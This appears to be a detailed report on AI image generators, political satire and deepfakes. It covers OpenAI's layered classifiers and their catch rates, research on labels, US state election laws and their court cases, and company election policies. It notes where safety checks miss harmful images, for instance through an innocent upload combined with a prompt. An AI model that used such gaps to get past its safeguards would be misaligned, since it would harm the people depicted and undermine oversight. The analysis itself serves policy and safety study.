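OpenAI described its checks on image generation in April 2026, when it released ChatGPT Images 2.0. Classifiers, models that sort material into categories, first check the wording of the request, and ChatGPT refuses if they find a violation. If the request passes, a second model checks everything that goes to the image generator, including any uploaded photograph. The generator then makes the picture, and the second model inspects it before the user sees it. A violation at any point stops the process.

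An uploaded photo and a prompt can each look harmless but combine to produce a cruel edit. For example, neither a portrait of a teacher nor an instruction to make someone look drunk breaks a rule on its own. For Images 2.5, OpenAI started analysing the upload and prompt together, but only the check on the finished picture can assess how believable it is.

OpenAI tested the 2.0 checks with prompts designed to produce forbidden images of every kind, including violent and sexual ones. The generator made 3,112 images, and an automated grader judged that 685 of them broke the rules. The prompt check would have caught 77.2% of these, and the image check 87.3%. Together they would have caught 96.1% and missed 27 images. The prompt check would have caught 69% of the images that the image check missed, slightly below its overall rate, so the two may share some weaknesses.

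Images 2.0 also has a "thinking" mode, which reasons about a request and can search the web before drawing. In the test, 6.7% of its images broke the rules, compared with 22.0% in the standard mode, because OpenAI trains the model to turn a bad request into a safe picture. The checks caught 87.5% of these bad images, a smaller share than in the standard mode. In each mode, slightly under 1% of all images broke the rules and got past the checks.

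These figures do not show how often the checks block harmless pictures. A system that refused every request would catch 100% of violations but also block all satire, so a satirist would also want to know the error rate for ordinary cartoons.

OpenAI published results by topic for Images 2.5. For the model called Sunburst, the political results were 90.4% safe images, 9.2% blocked and 0.35% unsafe images shown, while the sexual results were 10.4% safe and 89.1% blocked. A "safe" image may be a toned-down version of the request or a picture that OpenAI's policy allows. The political results therefore depend much more on what the generator draws and what the grader counts as a violation than on blocking.

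OpenAI did not split the political results by party or office, so the results cannot show whether a president got more protection than a challenger. It also put "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" in a category called "Other", together with religious satire and attempts to defeat the safeguards. In that category, 1.64% of prompts led to an unsafe image that the user would have seen. A fake image of the prime minister taking a bribe could belong in either the political category or "Other".

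### Working out who the person is

A company can avoid some of the difficulty by ignoring whether a person holds office. Willison's *Introducing 4o image generation* quotes OpenAI's March 2025 decision to apply the same safeguards to adult public figures drawn from a text prompt as to people in uploaded photographs. The system still has to estimate whether someone is an adult, but it doesn't have to identify officials, as it would under any rule that gave them more or less protection than other people.

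Google's filters for software developers look for famous people instead. Google Cloud lists a "Celebrity" category for photorealistic depictions, and the filters check both the prompt and the finished image for it. There is no category for officials or candidates, so the filters presumably treat a finance minister as a celebrity if they recognise the minister. For video, Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines* describe a similar block on any "prominent person", with exceptions for approved projects. Google's chatbot drew realistic images of Donald Trump and Joe Biden in the Tow Center's test, so the company does not seem to apply this restriction in all its products.

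The easiest way to identify someone is by name, but many people share names. In *Imagen 3 filter sensitivity*, a developer, mkcoder, reported that Google's system had blocked a request for a close-up of "John Smith's determined face" with an error code that Google lists under "Celebrity". This is a single anecdote, and someone replying on the forum only guessed that the model had connected the name with a well-known person. Blocking a fictional John Smith does little harm, but if officials had less protection than other people, a teacher with the same name as a minister could lose protection by mistake.

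Face recognition can distinguish between some people who share a name. A company could compare generated pictures with the official portraits of a few thousand office-holders, which would be far less intrusive than collecting photographs of the whole population. But a match does not show what the person has agreed to. In *Licensed celebrity likeness blocked by "prominent individuals" filter*, a developer complains that Google's system rejected videos of an artist who had signed a licence for them.

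A company that wants to cover officials also has to decide which ones. In July 2024, Harper, writing for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, proposed a minimum list of people whom image, video and voice generators should not depict deceptively. It includes national and statewide office-holders, candidates for those offices, and political appointees whose posts require confirmation, such as cabinet members and Supreme Court justices. Countries without states would use an equivalent level of government.

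The definition leaves out mayors, town councillors and people who have left office. It would not have covered Zohran Mamdani when he ran for mayor of New York, a city with more people than most American states. Under Harper's proposal, this omission gives a councillor less protection than a senator, but if a company used the same list to decide whom users may mock more freely, the councillor would get more protection.

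Any list also goes out of date. Harper notes that a chatbot's training data may be months or even years old, which is a particular problem with new candidates. A model might have no information about a challenger who entered politics last spring. It may also be wrong about people who have left office, and may go on treating Thomas Massie as a congressman for years after his term ends in January 2027.

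Web search could correct many of these errors by checking who holds an office today. OpenAI presents search in its thinking mode as a way to make better pictures, but it could serve this purpose too. Search would work well for a prime minister and fairly well for a councillor whose town has an up-to-date website. It would help less with a school board candidate whom no newspaper has covered.

If it remains unclear whether someone is an official, the system should treat them as private. When a councillor is wrongly treated as private, users lose a few realistic jokes but can still ask for a cartoon. Treating a private person as an official can do more harm, because that person may have to explain a convincing fake to an employer.

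### Telling satire from deception

The purpose of a picture is harder to establish than the identity of the person in it. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), which examines political uses of AI in Taiwan and India, separates "deep roasts", which mock candidates, from "deep fakes", which seriously present events that never happened. One of its examples of a deep roast is a social media filter that replaces the user's face with an angry candidate's. The two categories differ in tone, which a system has to infer from other features.

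Implausibility is probably the best of these. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) examined what TikTok and Instagram returned for hashtags such as #trump and #zelensky. Most of the AI satire of authority figures was photorealistic, but its scenes were too absurd to pass as real. A filter that blocked every photorealistic depiction of a politician would therefore block much harmless mockery. American courts also consider absurdity when they ask how a reasonable reader would understand a parody.

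What seems absurd depends on what the audience knows about the person. For *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate from Reality?* (2025), Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber made three fake videos of Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives. In the plausible one, she called for Republicans and Democrats to come closer together, as she had in real life. In the other two, she attacked her own party or praised the Republicans. They asked 601 people to write down their thoughts, without telling them that a video might be fake. Those who distrusted the plausible video mostly thought that Pelosi was insincere. The implausible videos also made people doubt the footage itself.

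A plausible fake, such as the sleeping prime minister, can therefore count against a politician even among sceptical viewers, because they doubt the politician rather than the image. Implausibility protects a schoolteacher even less, since few people outside the school know what would be out of character for that teacher.

Drawing style is easier for a system to detect. Farooq and de Vreese (2026), in *Deciphering authenticity in the age of AI*, showed disinformation images to 292 people in Britain. Participants were more likely to judge AI images authentic if they looked realistic, although they were less confident in those judgements. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, asked 165 people to sort real photographs from AI images. Their average accuracy was 54%, barely better than guessing. Pavão deliberately chose difficult images, so people probably do better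 with the average fake, but someone trying to deceive them would also choose convincing images.

The prompt for a satirical image often doesn't include the joke. A user may ask for a picture of a sleeping prime minister, for example, and add the punchline as a caption after downloading it. *SatireDecoder* (2025), a paper on teaching machines to understand satirical images, argues that analysing text alone cannot fully capture satire on social media.

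A comic setting can mislead too. Veltman (2026), in *Are you sure that Kimmel clip was real?*, reports on AI fakes of late-night hosts such as Jimmy Kimmel and Jon Stewart. Viewers expect jokes from these comedians, but in the clips someone has invented the hosts' words. A system that treated a studio audience as proof of satire would allow these fakes.

The user's stated purpose is even weaker evidence, as with the altered arrest photograph that the White House called a meme. Axios' *Trump's AI memes testing limits between satire and misinformation* (2025) reports that Republicans defended AI videos posted by President Trump, including one of him dumping brown sludge on protesters. "The president uses social media to make the point," said Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House. Nobody could mistake the sludge video for news, so it hardly needs that defence, whereas a believable video would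 need it but the claim would be little evidence of the video's actual purpose.

Harper suggested that if companies could not tell deceptive realistic images from harmless ones, they might have to prohibit both for a while. Models have become much better at interpreting pictures since 2024, but the same picture can be a joke on a comedian's page and a fraud on a fake news site. The company has to judge the picture before anyone posts it, so it should ask what a stranger who saw it without context would believe.

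### What labels do for viewers

A company could allow realistic satire and simply label it if labels worked well. In the most direct test of this, *I know it's a deepfake*, Lu and Yuan (2024) ran two experiments with 2,808 Americans. Participants watched deepfake parodies in which politicians reversed their real positions on climate change, with or without an AI disclaimer at the start. The disclaimer affected how well people understood the videos and whether they recognised the parody, so satirists cannot assume that an audience will react to a labelled parody as it would to an unlabelled one.

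In research on serious posts, labelling AI images had a small benefit and some side effects. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reports a survey of 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union, who judged whether the claims in 24 social media posts were true. When a false claim came with an AI image, people judged it correctly 84.9% of the time if the image had a label and 82.1% if it did not. But the labels made people less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI images. People in the groups that saw labels also more often believed false claims that came with genuine photographs.

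Participants seem to have taken the label as a judgment of the claim, although it described only the picture. A label on a satirical cartoon about a minister's real vote might therefore lead viewers to doubt that the vote took place. But the survey avoided clearly partisan posts and used only realistic AI images, so its results may not apply to cartoons.

Even people who know that a video is fake may be influenced by it. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports experiments with a deepfake in which a fictional local official, John Carter, admits taking a bribe. Without a warning, 86.5% of viewers concluded from the video that he was guilty. A warning that this particular video was a deepfake reduced the figure to 47.1%. In an earlier experiment with the same video, 28 of the 52 participants who accepted that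 it was fake still relied on it to find Carter guilty.

The result is striking, but the study's design may exaggerate it. Carter did not exist, so participants had almost no other information about him, and some may have treated the video as part of the story they were supposed to judge. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge this ambiguity and caution that people may respond differently to satirical deepfakes than to serious ones. Viewers know much more about a real prime minister and may find it easier to discount a fake. Carter is more comparable to a town councillor whom most voters have never heard of.

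The same experiment included a genuine video of the confession, with an actor playing Carter. When the researchers falsely described it as a deepfake, the share of viewers who found him guilty based on the video fell from 89.7% to 65.8%. A mistaken label could therefore help a corrupt official escape blame. Each group had fewer than 40 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

Viewers may remember that a video was fake and still be influenced by it. Tenhundfeld, Weber and colleagues (2024) labelled real and fake videos of Biden in *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker*, and participants later correctly identified 93.8% of the fakes. But Petrova (2026) describes newer research in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, in which fakes reduced support for politicians even among viewers who suspected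 the videos were fake, and fact-checks did not fully undo the loss.

Labels on text seem to do even less. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment in which messages about public policy persuaded Americans equally well whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the author, even though most participants believed the labels. An argument about paying student athletes can be sound whoever wrote it, so this result is less worrying than it sounds. But the experiment did not test an invented quotation from a senator, which would be false however good the argument in it.

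### Choosing a response

A system can do more than draw the picture or refuse. The table shows how five of its options apply to the request for a press photograph of the sleeping prime minister.

| Response | What the user gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | The realistic picture | Viewers may take it for news |
| Label | The same picture with a notice or a provenance mark | The notice may get lost, and the picture can influence people anyway |
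| Stylise | A cartoon of the prime minister asleep | It can still humiliate |
| Remove the name | A realistic picture of an unknown politician asleep | It no longer comments on the prime minister |
| Refuse | No picture | It also stops people who only wanted a joke |

Stylising is the best choice for this request. A cartoon makes the same comment on the prime minister's fitness for the job without producing false evidence of a nap. OpenAI has used this response around elections. Stylising everything would be a mistake, though, because an absurd scene deceives nobody and may be funnier if it looks real. A system that changes the style should tell the user, who may otherwise think the change is an error.

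Provenance marks are a useful addition to any response that produces a picture. OpenAI attaches metadata in an industry format called C2PA and, since Images 2.5, Google DeepMind's invisible watermark, SynthID. These marks help platforms and fact-checkers more than ordinary viewers, who cannot see them. Metadata can also disappear when someone uploads a file to a site that does not support the format.

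Removing the name works when the person hardly matters to the request. If a user wants a funny picture of a named teacher asleep at a meeting, a picture of an invented teacher may do just as well. Removing the name does not work for political satire, and it does not protect a teacher whose photograph the user has uploaded, because the face is still there. The system should refuse to make a realistic and embarrassing edit of that photograph without the teacher's consent.

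Users accept refusals more easily when they learn the reason. Google Cloud distinguishes a refusal by the model, which usually comes with a written reply, from a block by a filter, which may return only a category code. That code is enough for a developer, but it doesn't tell a cartoonist what was wrong with the cartoon. Harper recommended letting users appeal when a company enforces its rules against them. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) makes a similar case for labels, warning that classification errors may affect some languages and cultures more than others. A satirist in a small country would probably need to appeal more often than one in Washington, because models recognise that country's politicians and jokes less reliably.

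## Election laws on AI depictions of candidates

On the day before an election, a cartoon of a candidate asleep at a public meeting is legal in practically every American state, but a photorealistic picture of the same scene may not be. By July 2026, 31 states had passed laws on AI-generated election material, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*. Maryland, Minnesota, Oregon and Texas prohibit deceptive deepfakes even if they are labeled, while the other 27 generally allow labeled ones. Congress has passed no law on AI in political ads.

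The count includes laws that states can't fully enforce. Federal judges have blocked California's and Hawaii's laws, and in September 2026 another judge stopped Montana from applying its law to one political committee.

### What a typical statute covers

These laws mainly protect candidates, but some also cover officials who are not running. California's AB 2839, as the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California described it in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), applied to fakes of candidates, elected officials, election staff, ballots and voting machines. A law limited to candidates would protect the challenger in the sleeping scene, but it would protect the prime minister only if the prime minister was standing again, and it would not protect the schoolteacher. Election law therefore gives candidates more protection than private people, whereas American defamation law gives them less.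 This difference makes sense if election law is meant to protect voters rather than candidates' feelings.

Election laws normally treat material as "materially deceptive" only if it looks real. California's definition covered audio or visual media that would "falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record", which excludes a mocking poem or a forged press release. Many statutes also require likely harm to the candidate, so they don't cover flattering fakes. The Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026) describes an ad in which Jasmine Crockett, a Democrat running in the Texas Senate primary, used AI to make her crowd look bigger. That could also mislead voters, but a law that requires harm to the candidate would not apply.

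Most states with a time limit apply their laws for 90 days before an election. Texas uses 30 days, and Colorado uses 60 before a primary and 90 before a general election. California's window was the longest of these, at 120 days before an election and, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*, 60 days after it in some cases. A fake released late is more dangerous because there is less time to correct it. But people also remember fakes they saw months earlier, and a campaign can avoid a short window by publishing early.

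An absurd satirical video falls outside these laws because a reasonable person would not think it was real. Many statutes also explicitly exempt satire, which can protect jokes that look real. California's exemption applied only if the satirist labeled the material as digitally manipulated.

Liability usually falls on whoever distributes a fake or pays for it. Some states require proof of intent to deceive, while others also punish distributors who should have known the material was fabricated. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), an overview from the law firm Wiley, explains that the candidate can sue in most states, that California let anyone sue, and that only the state can enforce Maryland's law. Penalties range from small fines to prison.

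These laws typically exempt platforms and news organisations, and they mostly don't apply to the companies that make the models either. The Texas offence, for example, requires a person to create a deepfake video and cause its publication. A company that generates the video for a user does only the first. So when an image model refuses to draw a candidate taking a bribe, the reason is much more likely to be the company's own policy than one of these laws.

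### The ads of 2026

The 2026 midterm campaign was the first real test of these laws. That spring, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, began counting ads made or enhanced with AI. In late May, its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) reported that at least $19.7 million had been spent on them. In early September, the project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) raised the figure to just under $80 million, for at least 164 ads. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) reports that the total had reached $137 million, for 220 ads, by 11 October.

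*Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports a post-election total from the journalism institute Poynter that was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. That implies campaigns spent at most about $60,000 in 2024, so the multiple mainly reflects how little they spent before. *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) cites an estimate of more than $10 billion for all campaign advertising, so AI ads were still less than 2% of the total.

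Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the AI ads in the post-election count. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, suggested that Democrats risk their reputations by using a tool they want to regulate. James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, ran an ad titled "Made by humans, not AI".

About 70% of the ads had no AI disclaimer, according to Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026), a summary of *New York Times* reporting. The true share is probably higher, because the Wesleyan researchers found some of the ads by searching for disclaimers. An unlabelled ad is not necessarily illegal. Some of the unlabelled ads ran in states that require no label, and slightly more than half of all the ads contained no AI version of a real politician. Solender describes one such ad for Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New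 York, in which the Tooth Fairy can no longer afford to pay children.

Talarico was a frequent target. In June a Republican group, Citizens for Sanity, paid six figures for a campaign in which a fake Talarico wore a dress and sang about transgender children to the tune of "Favorite Things". In early September Ken Paxton's campaign posted a video of a fake Talarico defacing a Bible with crayon and reciting a version of Genesis in which God is "non-binary". Dale Leal notes that an AI notice appeared 20 seconds into the ad.

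Texas has one of the strictest laws on paper, but it did not apply until 4 October, after Citizens for Sanity and Paxton's campaign had both released their videos. A prosecutor could perhaps have acted if Paxton's campaign had republished the Bible video in October, but would have had to show that it was deceptive. The notice and the crayons would have helped the defence, but someone who watched only the first 20 seconds would have seen a convincing Talarico and no notice. Talarico told NBC that, as a state legislator, he had tried to ban AI deepfakes in campaigns.

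A label can also make a nasty fake legal. In Michigan, an ad by the group Front Line Action showed the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed playing a board game with cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". The ad stated, in writing and aloud, that it used AI. This told viewers that the game was not real, but the ad still implied that El-Sayed holds such views. Front Line Action defended the ad as based on his public statements and on records about him and his associates.

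The same scene included an AI version of El-Sayed's half-sister, Eman Abdelhadi, who was not running for office. Election laws centred on candidates give relatives little protection, so she would have to rely on defamation or likeness law.

Spencer Pratt's campaign for mayor of Los Angeles used AI quite differently, in cartoonish ads that Axios compared to memes. Such videos, like a cartoon of the sleeping challenger, would normally fail the reasonable-person test, so they are easy cases for legislators and need neither a label nor a satire exemption.

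In New York, state Democrats asked election officials to investigate a Republican ad in the governor's race because it lacked the label that state law requires on materially deceptive media. The campaign of Blakeman, the Republican candidate, replied that the ad was satire, which the law exempts. Blakeman had posted at least 22 AI attack ads between April and mid-October, and only a few disclosed the use of AI.

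The ads show why the exemption is difficult to apply. In one, Governor Kathy Hochul and New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, sell a "political delusion pill" that may cause "chronic wallet shrinkage". Few viewers could mistake that for a real event. Another shows Hochul at an upscale dinner and then outside a police precinct, where a man offers her crack. A still of the dinner could easily pass as a news photograph, since politicians do attend such events. Its makers did state on screen that they had asked AI for a truthful Hochul ad. If courts judged each ad as a whole, most of Blakeman's examples would probably count as satire, but a voter may see only part of an ad.

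Satirists can build the disclosure into the joke. In an ad by Stacy Garrity, who was running for governor of Pennsylvania, a fake Governor Josh Shapiro said that AI had made the ad, "thanks to big, beautiful data centers". Shapiro's spokesperson still called the ad dishonest. This criticism had some merit because the ad also attributed a statement about political contributions to him.

### California's laws in court

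The main court case arose from a parody video that Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, posted in July 2024. In it, an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labelled the video as parody. Governor Gavin Newsom denounced it, and on 17 September he signed AB 2839 and AB 2655. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Kohls, sued minutes later, according to its *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024). The satirical site The Babylon Bee and the social network X also sued separately.

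California's AB 2839 applied to people who distribute fakes. Judge John Mendez blocked it provisionally in October 2024 and permanently on 29 August 2025. He accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections, and mentioned the Biden robocall in New Hampshire, but ruled that the law restricted much more speech than that interest required.

Mendez found that AB 2839 discriminated by viewpoint because it punished fakes that could harm a candidate but allowed fakes that could help one. It also treated speakers differently. Broadcasters could comply by adding a disclaimer, as could candidates who made fakes of themselves, but other people faced a ban unless their work was satire. Laws like this must survive strict scrutiny, which requires a state to show that it chose the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling goal.

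California argued that it was only regulating something like defamation or fraud. Mendez disagreed because the law required no actual injury, only material "reasonably likely" to cause harm, and because any recipient of a fake could sue, so a politician's supporters could have sued hostile satirists. He also found the law unconstitutionally vague. According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, California could not say whether Kohls's video violated the law.

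California's law exempted satire, but the exemption required a label, and the law was defeated over that requirement. Kohls's lawyers said the required text was too large to fit on his videos, and the judge held that compelling such a label was an undue burden in itself. Wiley's overview attributes the defeats in California and Hawaii to missing satire exemptions, which is incorrect for California.

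Mendez suggested several narrower laws. California could ban false statements about when, where and how to vote, or fakes that actually cause voter interference or intimidation. It could also let only injured candidates sue. The first option would cover a robocall giving the wrong election date but not a fake of the challenger taking a bribe. For the bribery fake, Mendez pointed to existing remedies such as defamation. Defamation is a weak substitute late in a campaign, because a libel case can easily outlast the campaign and a candidate must prove actual malice.

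Mendez also relied on evidence that fact-checking by X's Community Notes and Grok already works at scale. That evidence is more persuasive for posts on X than for television ads, which carry no notes from other viewers. Still, California had the burden of proving that such alternatives would fail, and he found that it had offered no substantial evidence that they would.

AB 2655 would have required large platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates near an election when users reported them, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) explains. Mendez ruled against it on 5 August 2025 because it conflicted with section 230, which protects platforms as well as individual users. He did not need to decide whether it also violated the First Amendment. Congress could impose such a duty on platforms by amending section 230, but it could not overrule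 the constitutional decision on AB 2839.

California appealed on 19 September 2025. The two sides filed their main briefs in January and March 2026, and the Ninth Circuit had not ruled by August. According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's summary, the plaintiffs' brief defends the decision on AB 2655, so the appeal may not revive AB 2839 even if California wins. A narrower California law, AB 2355, was not at issue in these cases. It requires political committees to label realistic AI content in their ads.

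### Hawaii, Montana and Minnesota

Hawaii lost a similar case over Act 191, which prohibited people from recklessly distributing deceptive media that risked harming a candidate or changing how people voted, unless the media carried a disclaimer. A first offence could bring a $1,000 fine and 30 days in jail. In *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (2026), decided on 30 January in the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, Judge Shanlyn Park held that the law discriminated by content and speaker. The Federalist's *In a big win for free speech, judge blocks Hawaii law* (2026) quotes her conclusion that a compulsory disclaimer on satire "would kill the joke". *Regulating Political Deepfakes* (Calvert, 2026) notes that she blocked the law permanently.

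The research on parody labels described earlier gives some support to Park's view, because a disclaimer changed how viewers understood a video. But the objection that a label kills the joke is much stronger for an absurd video than for a realistic ad that a campaign merely calls satire.

Montana's case involved printed mailers in which a committee called Accountability in State Government had altered photographs of candidates to add pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three candidates complained to the state's election regulator under a 2025 law. The law requires disclaimers on negative political ads with AI-generated content, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). The regulator began investigating, and the committee and its treasurer, former legislator Dan Bartel, sued in May 2026.

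On 20 August, the day before the hearing, the regulator declared that the mailers were satire and that he would dismiss the complaints, as the committee's lawyers announced in *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026). The court went ahead anyway, and on 16 September it found that the law restricted speech based on content and viewpoint and was not narrow enough, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. The order is preliminary and protects only the plaintiffs, so Montana can still apply the law to others.

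The regulator's change of mind shows that satire exemptions can be hard to apply. The committee spent about four months of an election year under threat of enforcement before the state accepted that its mailers were satire. A pride flag added to a portrait is not obviously a joke. Some voters may have thought that the candidates had really posed with one, and a different regulator could have reached the opposite conclusion.

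Minnesota's law is harsher than any of these and is still in force. It criminalizes sharing a deepfake, even a labeled one, if the person knows it is fake and intends to hurt a candidate or influence an election. According to FindLaw, the law applies for 90 days before a party's nominating convention and during the voting period before an election.

The challengers have so far lost mostly on procedure. Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator, sued in September 2024. In January 2025, the trial judge, Laura Provinzino, refused to block the law because Kohls faced no real risk of prosecution, as viewers would not mistake his labelled parodies for reality, and Franson had waited too long to sue. In February 2026, a federal appeals panel also declined to block it, according to a news story reposted as *Minnesota law restricting deepfakes close to elections holds up in federal court*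 (RandySF, 2026).

X brought a separate case. Provinzino dismissed its section 230 claim on 2 December 2025 because X had not shown standing, meaning a concrete enough injury to sue over. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reports that she did not address X's First Amendment claim. X amended its complaint, and Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law* reports that Minnesota asked her to dismiss the amended version too, again arguing that X faced no credible threat of prosecution.

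These rulings do not establish that Minnesota's ban is constitutional. It restricts political speech more severely than the laws in California, Hawaii and Montana, so it would probably fail if a court applied the same reasoning. It has survived so far because Minnesota hardly ever enforces it, and nobody has yet persuaded a judge that the state is about to prosecute them.

### Bans and labels in other countries

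Several other democracies ban realistic fakes outright during a campaign, as Minnesota does. The European Union relies on labels.

| | Main rule | When it applies | Does a label make a realistic fake legal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | No campaigning with AI images, audio or video that are hard to tell from reality | Last 90 days before an election | No, though before that period a label is enough |
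| Brazil | No audio or video deepfakes that help or harm a candidacy | During the campaign, with stricter rules around voting day | No |
| Singapore | No realistic online election advertising that shows candidates saying or doing things they did not | From the calling of the election until polls close | No |
| European Union | Disclosure of deepfakes of any person | All year, since 2 August 2026 | Yes, under the AI Act |

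South Korea's ban, passed in December 2023, carries up to seven years in prison. It covers flattering material, so a candidate cannot campaign with a realistic AI double even if the double says nothing false. Singapore's 2024 law also covers fakes that help a candidate, so neither law has the viewpoint problem that Mendez found in California's. An American state could also ban favorable fakes, but its law would then restrict even more speech, and a judge might reject it as too broad.

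Singapore lets a candidate declare that a video is fake, and officials can then order people or platforms to take it down. Lying in the declaration is an offence. This process is much faster than a libel suit, but it depends on officials judging correctly while their own government is up for election. Cartoons remain legal because they are not realistic.

Brazil's electoral court banned deepfakes in 2024, and a candidate who breaks the ban can lose the right to run or, if already elected, the office. For the 2026 elections, the court also banned new AI depictions of candidates, even labelled ones, from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it. It also prohibited chatbots from recommending candidates, which makes Brazil one of the few countries to regulate AI providers directly in an election. A short total ban is reasonable because a fake that appears the night before the vote can't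 be corrected in time. The ban would also block harmless labelled parody, but only for about four days.

The EU's AI Act has no special rule for candidates. Article 50 requires anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial, unless they are acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity. A party or newspaper that published a realistic picture of the sleeping prime minister would have to label it, but a voter who made one for friends would not. The Act also requires companies that build generators to mark their output in a form that software can detect. Both duties began on 2 August 2026, but the July amendment gave companies until 2 December to start marking the output of generators already on the market.

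The European rule is lighter for satire. If a deepfake is part of an evidently satirical or artistic work, its maker must still disclose that it is artificial, but only in a way that does not spoil the work. A line in the credits of a comedy programme might be enough. This would have left Kohls much more room for his joke than California's rule, which required a prominent label on the satire itself. But it protects viewers less, because they may see a clip after someone has cut off the credits.

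## Company restrictions during elections and tests of whether they hold

Few election laws bind the companies that make image models, so what a model will draw shortly before a vote depends mostly on the companies' own rules. In March 2026 Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, wrote to technology companies recommending ways to limit deceptive material before the midterm elections on 3 November. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) compares what the companies had announced by June. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published plans mainly about generative AI and the midterms. Bernard notes that any such plan was risky because people on the right were already accusing AI companies of bias against conservatives.

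### OpenAI's campaign ban and its switch to cartoons

OpenAI's ban on scaled campaign messaging always applies, but it matters most around elections. OpenAI's guidance allows users to draft a speech or brainstorm slogans for someone to deliver in person. It prohibits using the company's products to mass-produce campaign emails, texts or robocalls, to tailor messages to groups of voters, or to work out which voter should get which message. Tailored messages break the rule even if a person checks each one before sending it. Campaigns also may not run public chatbots on OpenAI's models.

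Bernard points out that OpenAI's formal policy bans any use for political campaigning, while its election plan allows plenty of campaign work. A volunteer who read only the formal policy would think it banned even asking for help with a speech.

The ban depends on the amount of material and how it reaches voters, regardless of whether it is true, so an accurate leaflet adapted for twenty groups of voters breaks it. A single convincing fake picture of a challenger taking a bribe could do far more damage, but it is hardly "scaled", so OpenAI has to rely on its rules against deceptive media and against using people's likenesses without consent.

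On 20 October, two weeks before the midterms, OpenAI added a rule that requests for images that depict election interference or may discourage voting produce cartoons instead of photorealistic pictures (*Election information and safeguards in 2026*, 2026). The company wanted to reduce the risk that people mistake an imagined scene for "documentary evidence", while leaving room for social commentary. A cartoon can still break OpenAI's rules, for instance if it gives voters a false election date.

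This rule depends on what the picture shows, whoever is in it. A user who asks for someone stuffing a ballot box should get a drawing, whether the person shown is a senator or a schoolteacher helping at the polling station. This helps protect poll workers, most of whom are private people. Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, interviewed Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, who said election officials increasingly face threats of violence because of false claims about elections.

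The cartoon rule protects candidates much less. A photorealistic picture of the challenger asleep at a public meeting shows no election interference, and it discourages voting only in the loose sense that some supporters might lose enthusiasm. The same is true of the picture of the bribe. Unless OpenAI reads its rule very broadly, a user who asks for either picture faces only the restrictions that apply all year.

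OpenAI also refused political advertisements during the 2026 campaign and gave ChatGPT users voting information from Democracy Works, a non-profit that compiles it with election officials. OpenAI supports a bill in Congress that would ban people from knowingly distributing deceptive AI material about federal candidates. Bernard observes that neither this bill nor the other one OpenAI endorsed seems to burden the companies whose models make the material.

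### Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI

Anthropic's models do not generate images, video or audio, so its election measures concern text, such as fake press releases from candidates, and the actions of AI agents. Its rules prohibit roughly the same kinds of election abuse as OpenAI's, and it uses classifiers and a threat intelligence team to find violations. Before the midterms, it tested how its models responded to legitimate and illegitimate election requests, including requests to run a campaign autonomously. It ran these tests without the written instructions and monitoring that it adds later, so the results should reflect what the models had learned.

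Google's announced measures mainly address fakes that have already been made. The company pointed to its rules against deception in search and advertising, its rules on election misinformation on YouTube, and a YouTube likeness-detection tool that politicians can now use. It described no election limits on what Gemini or the video generator Veo would make. In June, Google's ordinary search page still omitted AI answers to election questions, although Gemini answered them.

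Meta had a similar plan. It promised to label AI-generated advertisements, look for provenance marks in ordinary posts and offer public figures extra account security. Bernard found nothing in the plan about the Meta AI chatbot, which also generates pictures. Google and Meta are right to work on distribution, since they own some of the platforms where fakes spread. But a picture made with Gemini can just as easily be posted on X, where Google's rules do not apply.

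xAI had no clear election policy at all. According to Bernard, who cites the *San Francisco Standard*, Grok would readily endorse candidates. Some much smaller companies had done more. ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, had a policy specifically on elections, as did the French model developer Mistral and the social media company Snap. Microsoft made several promises about political deepfakes before the 2024 elections but does not seem to have updated them for 2026.

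### What the companies tried in 2024

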